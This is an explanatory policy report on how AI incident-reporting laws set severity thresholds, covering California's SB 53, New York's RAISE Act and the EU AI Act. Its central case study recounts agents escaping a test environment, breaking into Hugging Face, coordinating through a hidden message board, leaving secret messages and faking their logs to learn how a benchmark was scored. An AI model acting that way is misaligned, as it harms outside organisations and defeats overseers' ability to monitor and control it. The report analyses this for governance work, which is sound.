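# Severity thresholds in AI risk rules: how they count many small harms and near misses

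## What a severity threshold is and how it counts harm

A severity threshold is the amount of harm above which a rule applies. Safety regulators have used such thresholds for decades in aviation, nuclear power, medical devices and workplaces, and legislators and companies now write them into rules for artificial intelligence. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), defines the catastrophes it covers as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sets its threshold for "severe harm" much higher, at thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

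A severity threshold is useful because no authority can investigate every bad answer from a chatbot, and a company needs to know in advance which events oblige it to act. Harm may come from one large accident, but it may also be diffuse, meaning small or hard to prove for each person and large in total. It may also come from a series of sub-threshold events, each of which did some harm, but less than the threshold. A near miss is an event that caused little or no harm but could plausibly have caused serious harm. How a rule treats diffuse harm, sub-threshold events and near misses depends mostly on parts of the threshold other than its headline number.

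### Five choices in one line

Anyone who drafts a severity threshold such as "more than 50 deaths in a single incident" must choose the kind of harm, the amount, the unit over which to count it, the causal link required, and what happens when the threshold is crossed.

Harm of a kind that isn't on a rule's list counts as zero, however large it is. Even the listed kinds may not be added together. An accident with 40 deaths, no injuries and $900 million of damage stays under both of California's thresholds. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found this problem when it applied a set of criteria with a five-level severity scale to ten AI incidents. The scale had no way to add up harm across categories. Two incidents, a wave of sexualised deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots, scored level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, although regulators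 were treating both as severe.

The same word can refer to very different amounts of harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people. California uses the same word for a risk that affects just over 50 people.

The unit may be one incident, one model, one company or one year. An incident boundary is the stated or implied rule for where one incident ends and another begins. An aggregation rule adds separate events or losses together before comparing the total with a threshold. Gomez and colleagues found no aggregation rule in the California statute. They contrast the statute with the European Union's regulation on digital resilience in finance, which requires financial firms to add up related computing incidents that share a root cause.

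A rule can define the causal link between an AI system and a harm loosely or strictly. The AI incident reporting form from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, covers direct causes, contributing factors, failures to act and human error. A rule that accepted only direct causes would count fewer harms towards the threshold. The usual legal test is whether the harm would have occurred without the AI system. That is manageable to determine when a machine crashes, but Gomez and colleagues found it unanswerable for a single conversation with a chatbot.

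When crossing a threshold has heavy consequences, it creates a cliff, where a small increase in measured harm or size brings a large jump in duties or penalties. Cliffs can produce bunching, an unusual number of cases recorded just on the favourable side of the threshold.

### Three jobs for one number

The same amount of harm can serve quite different purposes, and much confusion about thresholds comes from running them together.

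One job of a severity threshold is to select the risks a company must plan for before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI uses its "severe harm" threshold this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' safety documents, gave OpenAI 0% on the criterion of expressing risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability, because the company attaches no probabilities to its amounts of harm. Staff can use the threshold to identify which disasters to consider, but not to decide how unlikely a disaster has to be before they may proceed.

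A severity threshold can also serve as a reporting trigger, the condition that obliges someone to report an event to an authority. Under the EU's AI Act, a single death is enough. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious incidents.

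Passing a numerical threshold can also trigger a penalty or a halt. The AI company Magic's policy, for example, provides for delaying or pausing development when risk passes a set level.

A high threshold is easiest to defend for penalties and halts, where a mistaken decision does serious harm. If the same threshold triggers reporting, the authority learns of a problem only after a disaster. This is clearest with near misses. Suppose a company must plan for any event that could kill more than 50 people. Its plan must cover an AI system that breaks out of its test environment and could kill thousands. But if the company only has to report events that actually kill more than 50 people, it does not have to report such a breakout when nobody dies, even though it had to plan for one.

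A regulator can use more than one threshold. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats how far a risk has materialised and how an authority enforces reporting as separate dimensions of design. It also discusses voluntary reporting channels alongside mandatory thresholds.

### Thresholds that measure something else

AI rules also set thresholds for computing power, revenue and model capability. These mostly determine who a rule covers, and a regulator can apply them before any harm occurs, but readers easily mistake them for severity thresholds.

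Computing power means the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Operations are useful because they can be counted, but they track danger only roughly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using them as an initial filter, since better data, better architectures and more efficient algorithms can all make a model more capable without more training operations. A revenue threshold sorts companies by size, which spares small firms the paperwork but has no direct bearing on how much harm their products can do.

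Capability thresholds are the type most closely tied to harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines them as levels of ability at which access to a model would give someone significantly more power to cause severe harm than existing tools do. This definition contains a severity threshold, because "severe" has to mean some amount of harm.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

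The OECD's vocabulary for AI events is the most widely used. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) mainly distinguishes between actual and potential harm. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm: to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights or legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

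The scale ranks serious incidents, which include any death, above ordinary incidents. Disasters rank above both; they disrupt a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. No casualty figure separates a serious incident from a disaster. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses the scale in the OECD's reporting form, where the person reporting chooses from hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster.

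This scheme treats near misses as hazards, but some public collections include them alongside incidents. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, counts a "near harm event" as an incident, and the AIAAIC Repository includes events that only potentially cause harm. The EU's definition of a serious incident rests mainly on harm that has occurred. California's definition mixes the two approaches. Sidhu and colleagues point out that one of its four categories, a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, requires a materially increased risk of catastrophe but no injury. They leave open whether to standardise these definitions and where to draw the line between a near miss and an incident.

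Some of this is a dispute over labels, since a near miss filed as a hazard is still recorded. The label matters when a legal duty depends on whether an event counts as an "incident". As of April 2026, Gomez and colleagues knew of no binding AI framework that required near-miss reporting. Voluntary or informal sharing has not made up for this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for incident reporting and near-miss sharing. Because that figure covers both, the share for near misses alone could well be lower.

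The argument for compulsory reports is that developers are usually the only people who can see a dangerous event before it does damage, and they have the least reason to publicise it. But each time the duty to report is expanded, companies and the officials who read the reports have more work to do. Sidhu and colleagues present both positions without taking a side.

### One incident or many

The same paper lists a counting problem that bears even more directly on thresholds. It is unclear whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model when it falls on many people or arises across many separate deployments.

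People who maintain incident databases have had to improvise ways to count harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal was a long series of decisions with no obvious divisions between them. For repeats of a known failure, the database uses "variants", which *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced so that editors would not have to write up every occurrence in full. A variant has the same causes and AI systems as an incident already on record, and does similar harm.

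Other sources define a single incident differently. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) treats each harmful event or ongoing episode as one incident, together with any later lawsuits and investigations, and counts 9,001 incidents after merging three databases. The OECD's monitor uses software to compare summaries of news events and group similar ones, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The software adds articles to an event for up to four days. Later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, so the count depends partly on the timing of news coverage.

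Such differences are a nuisance for researchers. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so much goes unreported. The differences matter more for a legal threshold, since moving the boundary can create or remove a duty. Perset and Aranda chose the words "series of events" partly so that an accumulation of smaller incidents could amount to a serious one, but they give no test for deciding which events belong to the same series.

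### Three ways to add up harm

A little notation makes the options easier to compare. Number the events 1, 2, 3 and so on, write hᵢ for the harm of event i, and write T for the threshold. A rule can then apply when:

- some hᵢ > T (the single-incident rule)
- Σ hᵢ > T (the sum of all the harms, within whatever group and period an aggregation rule specifies)
- Σ pᵢhᵢ > T (the probability-weighted sum)

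In the weighted sum, hᵢ for a near miss is the harm it could have caused, and pᵢ is the probability that it would have caused that harm. For harm that occurred, pᵢ is 1. Perset and Aranda describe risk as a function of probability and severity, and multiplying the two is the simplest such function. Nuclear regulators already use probabilities in a related way.

Harm is never negative, so a sum of harms is at least as large as the largest harm in it. If both rules use the same T and all the events are in one group, anything that crosses T under the single-incident rule also crosses it under the summed rule. The weighted sum can only add to the cases that cross.

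Four imaginary events show how much the choice matters.

- Event A: one failure of an AI system kills 60 people at once.
- Event B: one flaw kills 3 people in each of 40 unconnected cases over a year, 120 deaths in all.
- Event C: an AI system causes two million people to lose $600 each, $1.2 billion in all.
- Event D: AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escape from a test. They hurt no one, but there was a 1 in 100 chance that they would kill 10,000 people, which makes 100 expected deaths.

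| Event | Largest single harm | Sum of harm done | Probability-weighted sum | More than 50 deaths in one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 deaths | 60 deaths | 60 deaths | Yes |
| B | 3 deaths | 120 deaths | 120 deaths | No |
| C | $600 | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | No |
| D | none | none | 100 expected deaths | No |

A threshold of more than 50 deaths in one incident covers only A, even though B killed twice as many people as A and D had more expected deaths than A. With the same threshold, a rule that sums deaths across incidents would also cover B, and one that weights deaths by their probability would cover D as well.

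C involves no deaths, so it has to be measured against a threshold in money. Whether it crosses a threshold of $1 billion in one incident depends entirely on what counts as one incident, because C can be treated as one loss of $1.2 billion or as two million losses of $600. Comparing C with the deaths in other cases requires a dollar value per death. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion give $20 million per person if they are read as an exchange rate, which the state's legislators may never have intended. At that rate C is equivalent to 60 deaths, the same as A.

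These results assume that the 40 cases in B are separate incidents and that T stays fixed. A rule that grouped the cases by root cause would count 120 deaths, well over the threshold. But it would have to cover a long enough period, because B averages only about 10 deaths a month, and someone would have to notice the common flaw, which is hard when the deaths are scattered three at a time. A legislature that moved to a summed rule might also raise T. If the threshold were "more than 100", B would still cross it, but A would not, and neither would D, at exactly 100.

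The ranking also treats every death alike, whether it comes with 59 others or with two. That is open to dispute, because sixty deaths in one hour can overwhelm hospitals in a way that 120 spread over a year do not, and the OECD's scheme distinguishes disasters by capacity to cope. A single-incident threshold is also much easier to apply, because nobody has to trace a shared cause or estimate the odds of something that never happened. Gomez and colleagues object that California's amounts leave a gap for moderate but real harm, but they accept that the amounts give clear trigger points.

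D's rank is the hardest to defend because it depends on a probability that a real investigator would have to estimate, and on counting an expected death as equal to an actual one. That equivalence is more plausible when deciding what to investigate than when deciding whom to punish. The weighted sum also treats luck inconsistently, since it counts the harm that D might have caused but only the 60 deaths that A did cause, even if A could have killed 600. A modest error in the estimated probability could change the result. If the chance of disaster was 1 in 200, D comes to 50 expected deaths and no longer meets a threshold of "more than 50".

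## California and New York: the single-incident line and the Hugging Face break-in

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. It requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and all frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The next month, a state official testified that the break-in had not met SB 53's threshold for a report. It fell short because of a few phrases in the statute, most of which legislators rewrote in the months before it passed.

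### The definition of catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an incident with 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries crosses the threshold.

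The incident must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

This list can matter more than the numbers. If a frontier model gave hospitals faulty dosing advice and 200 patients died, the deaths would probably fall outside the definition because bad advice is not on the list. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The law encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require them to.

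The definition also excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm that a model caused together with other software if the model made no material contribution. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the full act, also excludes a fall in the value of shares from loss of property, but counts intangible property. An AI system that destroyed $1.2 billion worth of data could therefore cross the threshold, but one that set off a stock-market crash could not do so through share prices alone.

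### Four kinds of reportable incident

The definition of catastrophic risk applies mainly to planning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must describe how they assess and manage such risks. Reporting depends on a separate definition, "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of incident.

| Clause | What has to happen | Harm needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them out | A death or bodily injury |
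| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a frontier model | A death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | None |

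A loss of control that breaks one person's arm is reportable, so the 50-person threshold matters less for reporting than many people suppose. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, mistakenly described loss of control under SB 53 as requiring 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

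Her description is much more accurate for cyberattacks, which usually damage data and cause financial losses without physically injuring anyone. If nobody is injured, property damage counts only under the catastrophe clause, and only if it exceeds $1 billion. A $900 million cyberattack that injured nobody would be reportable only if the model had also deceived its developer.

The deception clause is the only one that covers near misses, and it is easy to overlook. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August hearing, summarises the duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but omits deception.

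A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. An event that fits none of the four kinds of critical safety incident does not trigger the 24-hour deadline, even if the danger is imminent. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which only the Attorney General can seek.

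California has one source of information that does not depend on harm having occurred. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Their frameworks must cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight. But the companies write both the assessments and the summaries, and the act does not require the summaries to describe particular events.

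### How the threshold moved

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after his first attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The earlier bill used the term "critical harm" and referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number. Its monetary threshold was $500 million, half of SB 53's. For attacks on critical infrastructure, it counted damage from one cyberattack or a "series of cyberattacks", which allowed a limited form of aggregation. It also covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

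Under the bill's reporting rule, by contrast, developers would have had to report any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The increase would have had to come by one of several routes, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, the theft or escape of weights, and a critical failure of controls. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

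Wiener's new bill at first kept some of this breadth. The July 2025 draft, as set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), set its threshold at harm to more than 100 people or $1 billion in damage, arising from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". It required developers to report unauthorised access to weights even if no harm followed, and deception of the developer even without evidence of increased risk. They also had to report loss of control that caused any damage to money or property.

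Two months later, most of that was gone. A second staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) of 11 September, lists the changes and attributes them to "opposition concerns". One change limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. Others dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and several other business associations opposed it unless amended. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported it.

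| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | "Mass casualties" | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Money | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Unit | Includes a series of cyberattacks | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident |
| Theft of weights | Reportable if it raises the risk of critical harm | Always reportable | Reportable with death or injury |
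| Loss of control | Reportable if it raises the risk of critical harm | Reportable with death, injury or damage to money or property | Reportable with death or injury |

The amendments that lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 people to 50 also removed "scheme, or course of conduct". The lower number brings more events under the law, but the removal excludes harms that reach the threshold only when separate incidents are added together. Suppose Event A (60 deaths from one failure) and Event B (120 deaths in 40 separate cases) both involve conduct on the law's list. Under the July draft, Event A stayed below the threshold, and Event B crossed it if the 40 cases formed one course of conduct. Under the enacted law, only Event A crosses it.

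The act makes later corrections awkward. Newsom's office, defending SB 53 in 2026, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the law was designed to be updated as threats evolve. Each year the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who the law covers. This required review doesn't include the amounts of harm or the kinds of incident, so legislators would have to take up changes to those unprompted.

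### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change, but after it had passed. The version that the state's legislature approved in June 2025 set its threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. This required more casualties than California's final threshold, but the bill's reporting trigger was much broader. Developers would have had 72 hours to report certain incidents that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of such harm, even if no harm followed. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* compared the two bills while California's was awaiting signature. California's legislators had weakened the duty to report hacking so that it applied only when physical harm occurred, while New York's bill required reports even when there was only the potential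 for serious harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's framework and kept the 72-hour deadline. She signed them in March 2026, and the act takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois has followed with SB 315. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws in all three states cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that New York and Illinois had passed acts very similar to SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) describes those two laws as having stronger requirements. Both could be right, since a state can copy California's definitions and add tougher duties or shorter deadlines.

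Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so there is no federal severity threshold to compare with these. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has called for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development, and expects a chance to pass one in early 2027. SB 53 is an obvious template, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A narrow reporting trigger makes that problem worse, because an official who receives no report can't easily tell whether nothing happened or a company judged that its event didn't meet the trigger.

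### Arguments over a narrow trigger

Governor Newsom's 2024 veto message was partly a plea for caution about regulation. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules informed by an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for similar reasons, because it addresses demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical harms. On this view, a narrow law is a first step that produces the information needed to write better ones.

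Another reason for a narrow trigger is to limit the burden of reporting. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature wrote of alerting the public to serious risks while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. A narrow trigger also limits the workload of the Office of Emergency Services, which has to review every report a developer files. After the break-in, a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, because large technology companies deal with stolen passwords and failed intrusions all the time, and an emergency office that had to read about all of them might miss a serious one. A narrow trigger also leaves ordinary crimes and losses to the laws that already cover them.

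The burden argument is weaker for reports than for audits or penalties, though. SB 53's reporting form has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, so filing one doesn't have to expose a company to bad publicity. Finding out what happened takes more work than filing the report, but OpenAI had to do that work anyway. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told the hearing that outside firms were helping the company go through billions of agent actions.

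A more basic objection is that the law is supposed to generate evidence about risks, but a trigger that mostly depends on injuries generates it late. The Reason Foundation's defence of the law has the same weakness. *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi (2026) wrote with a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents this evidence as SB 53's answer to an "evidence dilemma": rules made too early may entrench bad policy, but rules made too late may leave people exposed. The report argues that California will still need to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

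Bauer-Kahan raised the practical side of this problem with the companies in August. She read SB 53 as leaving "gaping holes" in the state's information about cyberattacks that could be very significant without causing a billion dollars in damage, and she had a recent example.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models, one already public and the other an unreleased prototype, escaped an internal test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been measuring their hacking ability on a cybersecurity benchmark, with their usual safeguards reduced or switched off, and the agents were looking for material that would help them with the test. The Assembly's background paper cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions over those days. The agents also got into accounts on several other online services, and no human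 directed the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed the event on 21 July. It told the August hearing that it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed its own customers' data or had broadly accessed Hugging Face's customer data.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in with Redwood Research, another safety research group, and reported in late August 2026. According to Mission Local, around 1,200 agents had found a message board that agents were using to communicate without permission, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, more than stealing its answers.

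OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity as early as May. It also had the investigators agree not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. The findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did in that period, but provide little evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew and when. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar misbehaviour in the weeks before the attack and had not fixed the problem before the agents breached another company.

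### The break-in, clause by clause

When Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had come in through the state's new reporting portal, Snow gave no number. He said that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the state's position was that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold". He did not go through the clauses, which don't all lead to the same answer.

The break-in clearly does not meet the weights clause. The agents were looking for test material, and there is no report of unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. The clause also requires a death or an injury, so access alone would not be enough.

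The catastrophe clause doesn't cover the break-in because the harm was too small. The conduct is on the statutory list, since models that had evaded their developer's control carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But nobody died, and no one has suggested damage anywhere near a billion dollars.

Most people would call the incident a loss of control, as Bauer-Kahan did at the hearing. Lindsay said that the term has both technical and legal meanings and that he could not classify the incident until OpenAI's investigation was over. The classification makes no difference under SB 53, because nobody was injured. It might have been decisive under the July 2025 draft, because any damage to money or property would have been enough, and Hugging Face had to investigate and repair an intrusion in its production systems.

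The state's position is harder to defend on the remaining issue, deception. The clause requires a model to use deceptive techniques against its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Secret messages and faked activity logs look like good evidence of both the deception and its purpose, although the agents may have faked the logs for some reason internal to the test rather than to hide from OpenAI's staff.

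The deception must also take place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exception appears only in the deception clause, and it applies only to evaluations that developers designed to elicit deception. Mission Local summarizes the reporting duty more narrowly, as covering only incidents outside an evaluation, which would exclude the break-in. OpenAI designed its benchmark to elicit hacking. A company could reply that a test of hacking with the safeguards off also invites concealment, since hackers conceal things, but that stretches the word "designed" a good deal.

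The hardest question is whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the act doesn't give a baseline for the increase. If the baseline is the danger before the episode, OpenAI can argue that the risk didn't increase and may have fallen, since it stopped the tests, secured the prototype and rebuilt its test environment. But the episode was alarming compared with what people had reason to believe beforehand, as hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on a real company and covered some of their tracks. The word "demonstrates" fits this second reading better, because an event demonstrates a risk by revealing it.

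Even so, the risk must be catastrophic as the act defines it. The agents were working toward a good test result, which is quite different from sabotaging a power grid. Lindsay argued that the conditions were unusual and did not represent how OpenAI deploys its models. That argument only partly helps the company, because the statute covers risks from developing and using a model as well as from deploying it.

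The deception clause arguably required a report, though the weights, catastrophe and loss-of-control clauses clearly did not. Snow gave the state's view on 10 August, before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. His office later said that the law does not cover every cybersecurity incident, but the state has not publicly explained why the deception clause did not apply. It could still be right about the level of risk. The ambiguity also matters in practice because the developer is the first to decide whether an event shows "materially increased" risk, and it has a strong incentive to decide that it does not.

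### Other escapes, and a request to change the law

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Kyla Guru, who manages its policy on cyber threats, told the hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models reached the internet without breaking out, because a test environment meant to be isolated had been left connected by mistake. The organisations they entered had names similar to those in the exercise. Deception would be harder to show here than in OpenAI's case. Guru added that one of the models was not a frontier model, so the reporting duty does not cover it, whatever it did. Meta also disclosed a similar incident.

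The state did not learn of any of these events through SB 53. Snow acknowledged that officials knew of them because the companies had chosen to publish. Anthropic found its three cases only because OpenAI had described one, so a defender of the narrow trigger can fairly point to the value of voluntary disclosure. But Reuters later tied OpenAI to a May incident in which agents had taken over a German website. Mission Local notes that the company had not disclosed that incident, and that SB 53 did not cover it either. Officials who rely on voluntary disclosure cannot know how many incidents companies have left unpublished.

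Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a legal duty to disclose such hacks. On 21 August OpenAI itself asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

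That definition uses the word "could" and contains no number, so it would replace a severity threshold with a description of dangerous conduct. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly meet it. But the definition covers only intrusions that threaten someone else's confidential data, so an agent that escaped and shut down a water plant without reading any files might not qualify. The request also suggests that SB 53 doesn't cover models before release, which is only partly true of its reporting duty. That duty applies to any critical safety incident involving a developer's frontier models, and the state's form must ask whether the incident involved internal use. The requirement of injury or deception was the larger obstacle in July.

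Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group whose sister organisation co-sponsored SB 53, teased OpenAI about its history with the bill but welcomed OpenAI's proposal, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers. A Business Insider reporter suggested, more cynically, that OpenAI was advertising how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then taking credit for slowing them down. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and The Next Web doubted that the changes could pass in time. The legislature did approve another measure, SB 813, which MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) describes as a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. These assessments could reveal dangers before an incident, but they would not change what a developer must report after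 one.

Wiener also told Mission Local that he believed the earlier SB 1047 would have covered the break-in had Newsom signed it. The bill's wording gives him a good case. The agents acted in ways no user had requested and OpenAI's controls failed, and SB 1047 listed both as possible grounds for a reportable incident. The event would still have had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, and much the same judgment makes SB 53's deception clause uncertain. But SB 1047 required no deception and made no exception for evaluations, so a company would have had fewer grounds for staying silent. The bill might not have prevented the break-in, though Calvin thinks that mandatory audits could have helped. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret it, and Khanna argued that regulation belongs at the federal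 level.

### The lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the break-in, and the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state's central allegation, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026), is that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The allegation concerns how OpenAI built and tested its models and does not depend on whether the company should have filed a report.

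SB 53 allows such a case because its duties add to a company's obligations under other laws and don't replace them. The severity threshold therefore limited what OpenAI had to tell the state, but not what the state could sue over. That weakens one argument for a wide reporting trigger, since companies can face consequences for events below the threshold. But the state is suing over an event that, on its emergency office's reading, OpenAI could lawfully have kept from it, and a lawsuit is hard to bring over an event that no one has disclosed.

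### The four test events under SB 53

Assume that a frontier model is involved in each case.

- Event A (60 deaths at once) is reportable if the model did something on the statutory list or its developer lost control of it, but an ordinary malfunction might be neither.
- Event B (3 deaths in each of 40 cases) is not reportable as a whole, though each case is reportable separately if it involved a loss of control.
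- Event C (two million losses of $600) is reportable only if the losses form a single incident, a term the act does not define, and the model caused them through listed conduct such as theft by false pretence.
- Event D (the harmless escape that could have killed 10,000) is reportable only if the agents deceived their developer, and otherwise the state need never hear of it.

For B, a developer might have to send the state 40 reports about one flaw, and officials would have to notice the pattern themselves. D resembles the Hugging Face break-in but is far more dangerous. Whether it is reportable depends on how the agents got out, regardless of how many people they might have killed.

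The first public sign of how the state applies these definitions should be the Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, due on 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must give anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents the office has reviewed. If the office keeps to the position Snow gave in August, those incidents will not include the Hugging Face break-in.

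## The European Union: serious incidents and Grok's sexualised images

The European Union's AI Act sets no minimum number of casualties for a reportable incident. One death is enough, but the harm must have happened, so a near miss is not a "serious incident" however bad it could have been. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counted only two jurisdictions, the EU and China, with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

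The Act requires two groups of providers to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers providers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and AI built into regulated products. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the largest models. Article 55 matters more now because the EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules.

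### The four limbs of a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

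The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, which has drawn broad criticism from industry. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) tries to clarify them for high-risk systems.

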